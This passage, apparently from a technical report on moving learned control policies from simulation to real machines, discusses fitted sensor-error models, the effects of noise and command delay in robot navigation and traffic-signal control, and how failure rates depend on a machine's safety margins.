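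Fitted models have two weaknesses. Measuring how much a bias varies between flights takes many flights, however long each one is. With three flights, the 95% confidence interval for the bias's standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to about six times that value. The errors may also depend on how the machine moves. Camera images blur more in fast turns, so if the retrained policy flies faster than the one that collected the data, the errors may fall outside the range the model was fitted to. New recordings under the retrained policy would show whether they do.

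### Why noise is minor in some systems and ruinous in others

The 1 to 3% losses in *NavRL++* and the gridlock in Bullhead City are compatible results. One difference is how much noise reaches the policy. On the real robots, the navigation policy receives obstacle tracks smoothed by a Kalman filter and a map that accumulates many distance readings. The traffic controller received noisy readings directly, and passing them through a network that estimated the true values cut its increase in Bullhead City from 989 seconds to 22.

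Delayed commands did more damage than any other mismatch in *Sim2Signal*, but did little in *NavRL++*. The navigation delays in *NavRL++* were at most a tenth of a second, in which a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres. The traffic delays in *Sim2Signal* lasted 20 to 60 seconds, or two to six decisions. Even then, methods that predicted the traffic at the time the command would take effect recovered most of the losses. Training under the delay without such a prediction recovered much less.

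The failure rate also depends on how far the state can move before the machine can't recover. With a gain of 0.5, sensor noise of 0.3 and the usual disturbance, the example plant's state has a standard deviation of 0.25. If a run of 250 steps fails once the state passes ±1, fewer than about 2% of runs fail. With the same policy, plant and noise but a limit of ±0.5, the state would spend nearly 5% of its time beyond the limit, and almost every run fails. A small measured loss is therefore weak evidence about a machine with less room for error, and the designer has to repeat the test with that machine's own limits.
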